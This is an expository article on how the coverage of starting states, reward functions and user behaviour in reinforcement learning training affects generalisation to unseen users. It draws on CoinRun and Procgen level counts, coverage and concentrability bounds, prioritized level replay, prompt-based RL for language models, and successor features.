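# Coverage of starting states and reward functions in reinforcement learning, and generalisation to unseen users

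## What training samples and what a new user brings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and chat assistants built on large language models. Such training always uses a sample of opening situations, purposes, and people or programs that imitate people. After release, new users bring their own situations, purposes and habits to the assistant. How well its performance carries over to them depends on how the sample relates to what they bring, and reinforcement learning theory has fairly exact terms for that relation.

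### States, returns and regret

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a household assistant that cooks dinner, the state is what the kitchen contains, what is on the stove and what the person has said so far. The actions include chopping, frying and asking a question, and the reward is 1 when the dish the person wanted reaches the table. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters, which for a chat assistant is the whole conversation so far.

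A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one dinner, one conversation), with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. A policy's occupancy is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

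d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · Pr(state s and action a at step t)

These numbers add up to 1 over all pairs, and the average reward under them, divided by 1 − γ, is the expected return. A mistake in a state that the policy never reaches therefore does not lower the expected return. Regret is the best achievable expected return minus the policy's own. If the best cook succeeds with 95% of dinners and the trained one with 80%, the regret is 0.15. Chi and colleagues also use "regret" for the total shortfall over all episodes of learning, but only the finished policy's shortfall affects a new user, who arrives after learning has ended.

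### One draw at the start of each episode

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues start each episode with a single draw from a joint distribution over the starting state s₀ and the reward parameters θ, which specify what the person wants. Only the person observes θ, but the machine receives the same reward as the person. Later work calls such set-ups assistance games. In the cooking task of *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), θ is a recipe, and both players score 1 if they make it.

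The 2016 model has no distribution over ways of behaving. Its ideal solution is a pair of policies, one for the person and one for the machine, on which the two could agree before the person learns θ. Strangers make no such agreement. A third item therefore has to go into the draw, the user's behaviour h: how this person acts and answers, given what they want. Training then has a distribution P(s₀, θ, h), and the expected performance of a policy π is an average over it:

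J(π; P) = Σ P(s₀, θ, h) · R(π; s₀, θ, h)

Here R is the expected return of an episode that starts in s₀ with a person who wants θ and behaves as h. The formula for deployment is the same, but with a different distribution, Q, in place of P.

When the assistant can't observe the user's goal, the mix of training users matters even to a perfect learner, because it can change which policy is best. Suppose that nine in ten training users who say "make dinner" want soup, one in ten wants curry, and a question would annoy them more than it would help. The best policy is to make soup without asking. If new users have the opposite tastes, that policy fails nine times in ten, even though it was optimal for the training users. When the assistant observes the full state, including the goal, at least one policy is best from every starting state, so a different mix of starting states changes only which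 parts of that policy the assistant can learn in training.

A cook's success is easy to check, but nobody can write down the reward for a good chat answer, so developers usually fit a reward model to raters' comparisons, commonly using the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to the same prompt changes nothing, because only differences count. The formula has no θ and uses one reward function for everybody, so a single set of scores is fitted to the choices of raters who want different things. A low average error on the comparisons also does not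 guarantee a good policy, a problem called error-regret mismatch.

### Three ways of being new

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, formalise all this as a contextual Markov decision process. A context is drawn at the start of each episode and stays fixed throughout. It determines where the episode begins, how states follow one another, what earns reward and what the policy observes. In one of their examples, from medicine, each new patient is a new context, because patients differ in their measurements and in how they react to treatment. They add that other agents can be treated mathematically as part of the rule for the next state. h belongs in that rule, because a person who answers differently changes which state the assistant faces next.

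A new user can differ from those seen in training only in the starting state. For example, the person wants a soup seen in training and behaves in a familiar way, but the gas is off. In a chat, the starting state is the opening message with its context, such as a contract in a format that no training conversation contained. This kind of novelty is at least visible from the first step.

A new reward function may not be visible in the starting state. For example, two people can send the same first message containing broken code, one wanting it repaired and the other wanting to understand the mistake. If training contained only people who wanted repairs, the second person is new only in their reward function, θ.

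People with the same starting state and the same goal still differ in how they act. One cook's companion corrects the seasoning at once, while another says "fine" and leaves half the food. In a chat, users differ in how much they reveal, whether they complain, and when they give up. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares a "literal" person, who simply pursues the goal, with a "pedagogic" one, who acts so as to teach it to a robot. The robot may assume the wrong kind of person. In any game where both sides share the payoff, a robot that mistakes a pedagogic person for a literal one does better than a robot that makes the opposite mistake.

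As of early 2023, experiments had covered changes in state, which are the easiest to see, more than changes in reward or dynamics. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the state, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, and none varies only the reward. They attribute this to engineering, because rearranging objects in a simulator is easier than making its physics adjustable, and varying the reward requires deciding how to tell the policy which goal applies.

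### Pairs

Training can include every starting state and every goal without including every combination of them. Ten kitchens and ten recipes make 100 pairs. If training pairs each kitchen with a single, different recipe, it covers every kitchen and every recipe but only 10 of the pairs. A policy that ignores the user's request and cooks the recipe paired with the kitchen then succeeds in every training episode. With new users who bring all 100 pairs equally often, it succeeds in one episode out of ten. The training reward does not distinguish this policy from one that follows the request, so there is no particular reason for training to produce the one that does. If users can also behave in five different ways, the 100 pairs become 500 triples, and the same 10 episodes cover 2% of them.

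Chat data can easily have this structure. If every user in the training data who opens with a symptom wants reassurance, and every user who opens with a spreadsheet wants a formula, then the topic predicts what the user wants, and the user's later replies add no information about it.

### The coverage ratio

The coverage ratio C is the largest value of Q(s₀, θ, h) / P(s₀, θ, h) over everything that can occur in deployment. The deployment loss is the sum of Q times the loss in each case, and Q is at most C times P in every case. So for any loss that is never negative, such as the failure rate, the deployment loss is at most C times the training loss. *Compositionality in Time Series* (2025), a paper about clinical data that credits the idea to Ben-David and Urner (2014), proves the stronger result that the density ratio stays below C everywhere exactly when the expected loss of every possible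 predictor grows by no more than a factor of C. Improving on this bound requires knowing something about the particular policy.

Suppose that a type of user makes up 1% of training episodes and 20% of deployment, so that C = 20, and that the average failure rate in training is 1%. If the failures are spread evenly over users, the rate after release is still 1%. But they may all fall on the rare type, in which case the assistant always fails these users and the rate after release is 20%, the maximum the bound allows. Guaranteeing a failure rate of 2% in deployment requires either lowering the training average to 0.1% or raising the rare type's share of training to 10%, which reduces C to 2, with a training average of 1%.

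The bound requires that an episode with the same start, goal and behaviour go the same way before and after release, and that the loss be defined for each case separately. Failure meets the second condition, but regret against the best policy for the whole mix does not. The soup cook above has zero regret in training and 0.8 among the curry eaters, and multiplying zero by any finite C still gives zero. Its failure rate rises from 10% to 90%, which is within the bound because C is 9.

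When a case has zero probability in training, as in the example of the ten kitchens, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Spreading just a tenth of the episodes equally over the 90 missing pairs lowers C from infinity to 9.

In the theory of offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of records, the same ratio is called the concentrability coefficient and is computed over occupancies. Chi and colleagues divide the best policy's occupancy of each state-action pair by that pair's share of the data and take the maximum. If one policy acts both in training and after release, its occupancy cannot shift by more than the factor C, because it is a weighted average over starting draws. The coefficient can be much larger when the records come from a different policy. Suppose that a conversation goes well only if the assistant gives one particular reply at each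 of ten turns, and that the policy behind the records gave it half of the time. The data then contain the complete good conversation with probability 1/1024, and the coefficient is about 1,000 even if the records come from exactly the right users. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an infinite coefficient makes consistent improvement impossible without further assumptions. Requiring the data to cover all policies makes the coefficient grow with the number of states, because almost every state is reached by some policy, as Che (2025) points out in *A Tutorial* using positions in Go. The usual theory therefore requires only that the data cover one good policy.

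In work on language models, "coverage" can also refer to answers. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses it for the probability that a pre-trained model gives to high-quality responses, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models without such coverage failed completely to learn the desired behaviour from sparse rewards. A model can be capable of the right answer for a certain kind of user even if reinforcement learning never presents such a user. The coverage ratio measures only whether such users appear in training.

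### Between the samples and beyond them

The ratio does not measure how close a new user is to the users in training. If training included only users who like mild or hot food, C is infinite both for a user who likes dinner moderately spicy and for one who wants the assistant to do their taxes. Yet a neural network that handles mild and hot will often handle moderately spicy too. Kirk and colleagues therefore distinguish interpolation, where the new context lies within the range of the training contexts, from extrapolation, where it lies outside. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) still uses this distinction, evaluating its policies on one set of contexts of each kind.

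Unseen pairs fall between the two. In the survey's example, a simulator trains a policy with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 is a new combination of old values, which the survey calls combinatorial interpolation, while friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5 is extrapolation. The survey also describes combinatorial interpolation as the convex hull of the training set, roughly the area inside a rubber band stretched around it. But the pair 0.5 and 0.5 lies outside that hull, so it is more useful to read the term as meaning a new combination of seen values. The policy was never trained with both quantities varying together, and Kirk and colleagues expect this to make the new combinations much harder.

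Recipes and purposes mostly have no order, so nothing lies between two of them. For unordered factors, interpolation can only mean a known value in a new combination, and a new value is always extrapolation. The survey ranks that last case as the hardest and gives no reason to expect a standard method to get entirely unseen values right. Handling them takes something from outside the sample, such as prior knowledge, an assumption about how contexts relate, or adaptation on the spot. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) relies on an assumption about how contexts relate. It treats transitions and rewards as approximately linear around a training context and generates artificial experience for the neighbouring ones. This suits a friction coefficient, but for a person's aims, someone would first have to define which aims are neighbours.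 Language models have a good deal of prior knowledge from pre-training, which the survey's typical policy, trained from scratch, did not have, so the survey's conclusion about new values may apply to them only in part.

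## Starting states: which ones and how many

A household assistant whose training episodes all begin in a tidy kitchen can learn to cook perfectly there and still act at random when the sink is full of dirty pans. Once it has learnt to keep the kitchen tidy, it stops encountering untidy ones, so training no longer corrects its actions in them. A new user whose kitchen is already untidy gets those uncorrected actions. One policy can be best in both kitchens, so training only has to include both, either by starting episodes in each or through episodes that start in one and reach the other. The obvious remedy is to draw more starting states, but we then need to know how many are enough.

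### How many levels game-playing agents needed

The best-known measurements come from video games in which a program builds each level from a random number, the seed. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built one such game, CoinRun, for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the left edge of the level and must get past obstacles that kill on contact to reach a coin at the right edge. Only the coin earns a reward. The team trained agents from scratch on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and then played new levels from the same generator. The team repeated the experiment with random mazes, where the agent sees only the cells around it. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

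| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new | Mazes, training | Mazes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels solved nearly all of them and two thirds of new levels. An agent trained on 16,000 levels did almost as well on new levels as on its training levels, although it had seen fewer than one in 250,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion seeds the generator accepts. The coverage ratio here is infinite because it treats all seeds as unrelated, but the levels share pits, platforms and monsters, which a network can learn.

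The number of starts needed therefore depends on the game, the network and the two distributions. Mazes took several times as many levels as CoinRun. Trained on 500 CoinRun levels, a simple three-layer convolutional network solved 70.5% of new levels and a deeper one solved 80.3%. In a harder variant with several coins per level, the average score on the training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then climbed to 15.2 with 409,600. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the climb to an accidental curriculum, in which a large set of levels makes the agent more likely to learn skills that also help on other training levels.

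Their follow-up, Procgen, extended the measurement to 16 games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found strong overfitting to small training sets in almost all of them, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also trained agents with every episode starting on the same first level and moving to the next in a fixed order after each success. These agents became competent on the early levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Shuffling the order showed that they had learnt almost nothing about the game in general, so long episodes had not made up for the single start. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still described standard algorithms as leaving significant gaps in all 16 games under the usual protocol of 200 or 500 training levels.

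### Why a small sample changes the best policy

An agent trained from too few starting states can make mistakes in unfamiliar states and, worse, learn the wrong kind of strategy. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that always shows the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so map reading succeeds more often there and training selects it. If the robot then misreads one in five maps in new zoos, peeking would have been better, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

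The map contains all the information needed, so the task is fully observed by the usual definition, but the robot has not learned how to read new maps. Ghosh and colleagues express this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Many possible worlds agree with everything that happened in training and differ elsewhere. At the start of each episode, one of these worlds is drawn with a probability that reflects the training evidence, and the agent acts in it without knowing which one. They call this the epistemic POMDP and prove that a policy's expected return in it equals its expected return after training, if the prior beliefs about possible worlds were right.

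A guessing game illustrates the effect on the policy. The agent sees a picture and guesses what the object is until it is right, losing a point for each wrong answer. Suppose the training evidence gives a new picture an 80% chance of being a shirt and a 20% chance of being a coat. A standard algorithm produces a policy that always gives the same answer to the same picture, in this case "shirt". If the picture is a coat, the agent repeats "shirt" forever and loses 100 points at a discount factor of 0.99, so its average loss is 20 points. Guessing by elimination, with "shirt" first and then "coat", loses 0.2 points on average. An agent with no memory of its earlier guesses can't do that. Its best option is to answer at random with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 80% and 20%, which means saying "shirt" two times in three and losing about 0.8 points on average. On training pictures,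 where the agent knows the answer, the fixed policy and guessing by elimination score the same.

So the best policy for new starts generally needs memory, and without memory it generally needs randomness. It may have to take actions that are second best in every possible world. Peeking is such an action for a robot that is certain the map is readable but doesn't know how to read it. This may help explain why, in CoinRun, adding randomness to the agent's actions improved performance on new levels more than standard remedies for overfitting such as dropout. But the right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent should be in each state, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that setting it by a general-purpose rule can do arbitrarily badly.

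They tested a rough approximation to the ideal policy. They trained four policies on overlapping resamples of the same 200 Procgen levels, penalising disagreement between them, then combined them into a final policy that did not rule out any action one of them favoured. On new levels, the combined policy clearly beat proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 maze levels for training, PPO's score on new mazes fell below that of the untrained policy, while the combined policy avoided this decline. As the paper acknowledges, four resamples only crudely represent all possible worlds, so the experiment supports the general argument more than its details.

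How much this matters depends on how much doubt the training sample leaves and on whether the episode offers a chance to recover. After 16,000 CoinRun levels, little doubt remained. In a chat, the counterpart of peeking is asking a question or opening the file before answering. If the assistant can learn to answer every training conversation correctly from its opening message, checking first only adds time, and training will remove a habit the assistant would have needed with unseen users.

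### Starts within reach of training, and starts beyond it

During training, an agent may pass through states it never starts in. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) calls a state reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it with non-zero probability from a training start. Any state that can follow a reachable state is also reachable, so a policy that is optimal in all reachable states is optimal from any reachable new start. Ordinary training doesn't aim for that, because it concentrates on the states that a good policy visits from the training starts. For example, an agent that learns to leave a room by the nearest door doesn't need to know what to do in the far corner unless an episode begins there.

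Their experiment used a small grid of four rooms in which the agent could turn left, turn right or step forward, and earned a reward for reaching a goal. It trained from 40 starts that differed in the agent's position and direction, the goal and the doorway layout. For the first test, the researchers took each training start and changed only the agent's position and direction. The agent could have reached all 40 of these new starts during training. For the second test, they took the same 40 and replaced the doorway layouts with ones that had not occurred in training, so the agent could not have reached any of them.

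The agent learned from a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the algorithm draws its training examples. The buffer was big enough to keep every step. The researchers made its contents more diverse by letting the agent explore for longer. The agent began with purely random actions, and their share fell to 1% over the first 50,000 steps in the least exploratory version and over all 500,000 steps in the most exploratory one. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the versions did about equally well from the training starts. More exploration made the policy optimal in more of the reachable states, and it raised the return from the reachable new starts, as the theory predicts. It also raised the return from the unreachable ones, which the theory doesn't cover.

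When training ran for a million steps, performance on new starts began to fall after exploration had ended, because routine steps made up more and more of the buffer. Sampling every distinct state-action pair in the buffer equally, however often it had occurred, prevented the decline and improved performance on both kinds of new start, but slightly reduced it on the training starts. To find the source of the benefit, the researchers froze the early layers of trained networks and retrained the rest on narrow data from a good policy. Networks first trained on the more diverse buffer still did better, which suggests that the benefit came from how the network represented the grid and not from the final choice of action. That would also explain the improvement on unreachable starts, which were new layouts of a familiar kind. The evidence comes from one tiny world, and the researchers left open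 whether the result holds in larger ones.

The theorem is of little use for a chat assistant. If the state is the whole conversation so far, no sequence of replies leads from one opening message to a different one, so every new opening message is unreachable. Only the experimental finding about unreachable starts could apply, and that finding was for layouts similar to the training layouts. Exploring more within training conversations may still help with later turns, when the assistant's earlier replies have led to an unusual state.

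### Placing the start where learning needs it

Nothing obliges a developer to start training episodes where real ones start. A distribution chosen to help learning is often called a restart distribution, here written μ, while ρ stands for the starts in deployment. The theory of policy gradients, methods that repeatedly adjust a policy in the direction that most increases its return, shows what a good μ has to do. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, measure it with the distribution mismatch coefficient:

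D = max over states s of d\*(s) / μ(s)

Here d\*(s) is an optimal policy's occupancy of state s, over all actions, when episodes start from ρ. The coefficient appears in a bound on regret:

regret from ρ ≤ D / (1 − γ) · G

G is the largest first-order gain that the policy could still make from the training starts by moving towards another policy. Training has converged when G is close to zero.

In the proof, the regret from ρ is a sum over states of what the current policy would gain by choosing as the optimal policy does, weighted by how often the optimal policy visits each state. The gradient contains the same possible gains, weighted by how often the current policy visits each state. Since the best available gain in a state is never negative, replacing the current policy's weights with the optimal policy's multiplies the total by at most the largest ratio of optimal to current weight.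 The current policy spends at least (1 − γ) · μ(s) of its time in each state s, because episodes start there with probability μ(s).

If the agent never visits a state, the gradient there is zero, however badly it would act. Suppose cooking dinner takes twelve steps with three options at each, only one of them right, and only the finished dish earns a reward. A policy that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 3¹² = 531,441 episodes, so at first there is almost nothing to learn from. Agarwal and colleagues give a similar chain in which every action has a reasonable probability, yet most policies perform poorly and have almost no gradient. If the cooking episodes instead start equally often at each of the twelve stages, one in twelve begins a single step from the end and succeeds a third of the time. Once the agent has learnt the last step, it can learn the one before it. With these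 starts D is at most 12, and in Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee for the simplest gradient method, the number of updates grows with the square of D.

*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that a uniform training distribution keeps such a mismatch at or below the number of states. D is more demanding than the coverage ratio because it compares the training starts with every state the optimal policy later visits. It can be infinite even when training and deployment start in the same states, though the agent may still reach those later states by exploring.

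The natural policy gradient, which rescales each update, does not depend on μ when gradients are exact and every action in every state has its own parameter. It then needs at most 2 / ((1 − γ)² ε) updates to bring regret down to ε, whatever the starting states. For policies that can only approximate the best one, as neural networks do, D appears again in the general bound, where it multiplies the approximation error. Restarts also require being able to put the world into a chosen state. A simulator allows this and can open a conversation with a real user's first message, but nobody can return an actual person to the middle of a conversation.

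### Choosing starts by estimated regret

Choosing starts uniformly spends many episodes on levels that the agent has already mastered or can't yet attempt. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced a method that picks the next training level by how much the agent seems likely to learn from it. The agent already predicts its return from each state, and after every episode the method scores the level by the average size of the errors in those predictions. The errors are largest on levels that the agent solves some of the time, because it soon learns to predict its return accurately on levels that it always fails or always solves.

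The method then ranks the levels and draws each with a probability proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β). With β = 1 and 200 levels, the top level receives 17% of these draws, compared with 0.5% under a uniform choice, and a lower β raises that share. Some draws go instead to levels the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores come from an earlier policy. Jiang and colleagues report better generalisation in 10 of the 16 Procgen games. Combined with a technique that alters the images during training, the method raised scores on new levels by more than 76% relative to a standard baseline.

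In environment design, a program constructs new levels. If it chose levels with the lowest return, it would produce impossible ones. Maximising regret avoids this, because even the best policy earns nothing on an impossible level, so the regret is zero. If the program could always find the level with the highest regret and the agent could fully adapt, the agent would achieve the smallest possible worst-case regret over all the levels the program can make. This guarantee would cover unseen starts without assuming how often each occurs.

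Nobody knows the best achievable return, so the method has to estimate regret, and estimates based on prediction errors can be too high or too low. If a coin toss decides the reward, prediction errors stay large even though there is no regret. If the agent fails every time on a level that a better policy would solve, regret is maximal but the prediction error is close to zero. An assistant trained this way would rarely return to a kind of user whom it always fails. Jiang and colleagues also warn that scores have to fall as the agent revisits a level, or the method can end up choosing only a few levels and the agent may overfit to them.

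Hidden preferences would cause trouble even if regret were measured perfectly. Whichever dish the cook in the soup and curry example makes, one group has high regret. The selection keeps sending that group until the cook switches dishes, and then the other group has high regret. Replay can also choose only among the levels in the training set, just as a builder can make levels only from the parts its designers gave it.

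### Prompts as starting states

For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, and the model is trained on a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. This changes how many starting states it needs. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on different sets of prompts, using a single reward model to score the answers. They tested it on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2, where another language model compares two answers and the score is a length-adjusted win rate). All scores are percentages.

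| Training prompts | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 mathematics | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| 5,000 mixed, mostly science | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| 1,000 chat | 76.4 | 83.5 | 34.8 |
| 3,000 chat | 78.6 | 80.5 | 46.4 |
| 5,000 chat | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the gain in mathematics and all of the gain in programming, but the score on open-ended requests was still rising steeply at 5,000. Models given more chat prompts were also trained for longer (15, 30 and 60 updates), so the effect of more prompts can't be separated from the effect of more training. The three sets of 5,000 prompts are easier to compare because the models trained on them had equal training. Among these, the kind of prompt made a difference of 27 points on open-ended requests and almost none in mathematics. The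 absolute win rates depend heavily on the judge. A second judge gave the model trained on 5,000 chat prompts 21.9%, compared with 61.2% from the first, though both placed it above the models trained only on checkable answers.

Other studies, such as *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), train on a single prompt. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology too. A synthetic problem that combined several disciplines did better than any single natural one, and the approach beat training on larger datasets across various reasoning benchmarks. By comparison, CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels failed a third of new levels.

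Pre-training probably explains the difference. A CoinRun agent has to learn what a pit is from its training levels, whereas a language model can often solve a problem some of the time before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to use the habits that lead to a right answer, such as working step by step and checking the result. These habits are useful in many problems, so strengthening them on one prompt strengthens them on others. Consistent with this, Yin and colleagues found that training on prompts with almost no programming raised the programming score by more than 20 points. One prompt can also supply a lot of practice, because each answer the model samples is a different path from the same starting state.

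The single prompt has to be one that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) explains why for the common methods that sample a group of answers to each prompt and compare their rewards. If the answers are all right or all wrong, their rewards don't differ and the prompt provides no learning signal, so cases that the model always fails contribute nothing, as with prioritised replay. A group of eight answers is all right or all wrong less than 1% of the time when the success rate is 50%, but 92% of the time when it is 1%. All-wrong groups are common early in training and all-right groups later, so at any moment the model is learning from fewer prompts than the dataset contains.

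None of this measures coverage of users. An answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong for everyone, so a model that gets better at reasoning gets better for everyone who asks. The best answer to a request for dinner ideas, feedback on a poem or help with a difficult letter depends on who is asking. Training on one such request, with one person's judgements, would cover one combination of starting state, goal and behaviour, and could just as well strengthen the habit of serving that person's taste. The open-ended scores of Yin and colleagues come closer to everyday use, but one reward model scored all the training answers, and the judges compared the test answers without regard to who was asking. Scoring another thousand opening messages the same way would add starting states but no new reward function.

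## Reward functions: serving a goal that was never trained on

Suppose a new user gives the household assistant an exact reward function, with a score for every state of the kitchen, and no training episode used it. The assistant has the goal but no policy for it. It could train on the new reward from scratch, but that might take millions of steps, and the user would have to wait. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get a good policy from what the agent learnt while pursuing other rewards, or no reward at all.

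### Giving the goal to the network

An ordinary value function Q(s, a) predicts the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A goal-conditioned or "universal" value function, Q(s, a, g), also takes a description of the goal g as input, and the agent picks the action with the highest value for the current goal. A single network can then apply what it learns about one goal to similar goals. For example, the routes to a grocery store and the coffee shop next door are the same until the last few steps, so most of what the network learns about reaching one also applies to the other.

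A network's value estimates for a goal it wasn't trained on are reliable only in states like those it has experienced. Training on a narrow set of goals also narrows the range of those states. Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) tested this with mazes in *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*. People and algorithms learned to fetch certain objects, then had to fetch another that lay close to a training route but had never been the target. Universal value functions almost never succeeded, because reaching the new object meant leaving the trained paths. People usually succeeded, and in the first experiment, with 100 participants, they partly reused a training path in a median of 67% of trials. An algorithm that spent part of its training simulating trips to nearby objects it wasn't pursuing did about as well as people.

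### Rewards as weighted sums of features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the network's guess with arithmetic. They assume that every reward function has the form

r = φ · w

Here φ is a list of d features, which are numbers that describe what happened in a step, and w is a list of d weights. For a dinner, the features might be how hot the food is, what it costs and how many pans it dirties. The features are the same for everyone, and people differ only in how much each one matters to them, so w replaces the reward parameters θ.

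A return is a discounted sum of rewards, so it is a weighted sum too:

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w, where ψ^π(s, a) = E[Σ γ^t φ_t]

The d numbers in ψ are the successor features of policy π. Each is the expected discounted total of one feature if the agent takes action a and then follows π. They don't depend on w, so once an agent has learnt how much heat, expense and washing-up a policy leads to, it can use d multiplications and no new experience to work out what the policy is worth to a new person.

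Generalised policy improvement turns a library of such policies into a policy for the new person. In each state, the agent computes ψ · w for every stored policy and every action, then takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues prove that this does at least as well as the best stored policy, and it can do better than all of them if different policies are best in different states. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the new policy can fall short of the best stored one by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

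People seem to do something similar. In *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a game in a brain scanner. Each of four cities held fixed numbers of three kinds of gem, and on each trial players saw a new list of prices before choosing a city. The gem numbers are the features and the prices are the weights. The table gives the profit in dollars for one of the four training price lists and one of the four test lists.

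| City | Gems of each kind | Training prices 1, −1, 0 | Test prices 1, 1, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120, 50, 110 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 90, 80, 190 | 10 | −20 |
| C | 140, 150, 40 | −10 | 250 |
| D | 60, 200, 20 | −140 | 240 |

The best city was A or D for every training list and B or C for every test list. A player who remembers only the two successful choices takes D at the test prices shown and earns 240 instead of 250. Across the four test lists, this strategy earns 165 on average, compared with 180 for perfect play and 77 for choosing at random. The participants earned 147. They chose A or D in 69% of test trials, where chance would give 50%, and in 93% of those cases they took the better of the two. *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* describes an earlier experiment by Tomov and Gershman with two-step decisions, in which people also carried old policies over to new tasks. But reusing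 old choices reduced earnings very little in the gem game, so the result leaves open whether people would do the same if it reduced their earnings a lot.

### How close a trained goal has to be

Barreto and colleagues also bound the loss compared with the best possible policy for the new weights w:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · distance from w to the nearest trained weights + ε)

φ_max is the largest length of the feature vector. The argument behind the bound is short. Let δ be the largest difference in any one step between the new reward and the reward of a trained goal. Replacing one reward with the other changes any policy's return by at most δ/(1 − γ). The stored policy is optimal for the trained goal, so under the new reward it can fall short of the optimum by at most twice that amount. With linear rewards, δ is at most φ_max times the distance between the two sets of weights, and generalised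 policy improvement does no worse than the stored policy, apart from the error ε.

With γ = 0.9, features of length at most 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10. If a trained goal is at distance 0.05 from the new goal, the loss is at most 20 × 0.05 = 1. At distance 0.5 the limit is 10, which already holds for any policy. The values also have to be accurate, because an error of 0.05 in them adds another 1 to the limit.

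The bound can be far too pessimistic. In the gem game, where each trial ends after one choice, so γ is 0, the bound allows a loss of about $1,000 at the test prices in the table, but the actual loss is $10. The bound uses only the nearest goal and doesn't account for how well the stored policies happen to suit the new goal.

The number of trained goals needed to guarantee a small loss for every possible goal grows exponentially with the number of features. With d features, a ball of radius 0.05 has 0.05^d of the volume of a ball of radius 1, so it takes at least 20^d trained goals to have one within 0.05 of every weight vector of length up to 1. That is 400 for two features, 160,000 for four and about 10 trillion for ten. With ten features, even a million trained goals leave some goal at least 0.25 from the nearest trained one.

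People's goals may have more structure than that. If their weights vary along only two directions, fewer than 1,700 well-placed training goals are enough to put everyone within 0.05 of at least one of them, however many features there are. But if a feature has zero weight in every training goal, a person who gives it a weight of 0.5 is at least 0.5 from all of them, however many there are. A developer therefore gains more from finding out how people's goals vary than from adding more training goals.

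Barreto and colleagues' experiments depended on such structure. In a simulated four-room building, an agent collected objects of three classes, and the reward for each class changed 250 times. The new method earned more than twice as much reward as an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as learning without reuse. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on four of twelve target positions and also improved on the other eight. The weight vectors of any two targets were 1.41 apart, so the bound gave no useful guarantee. But the features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the researchers had already supplied a feature for each unseen goal.

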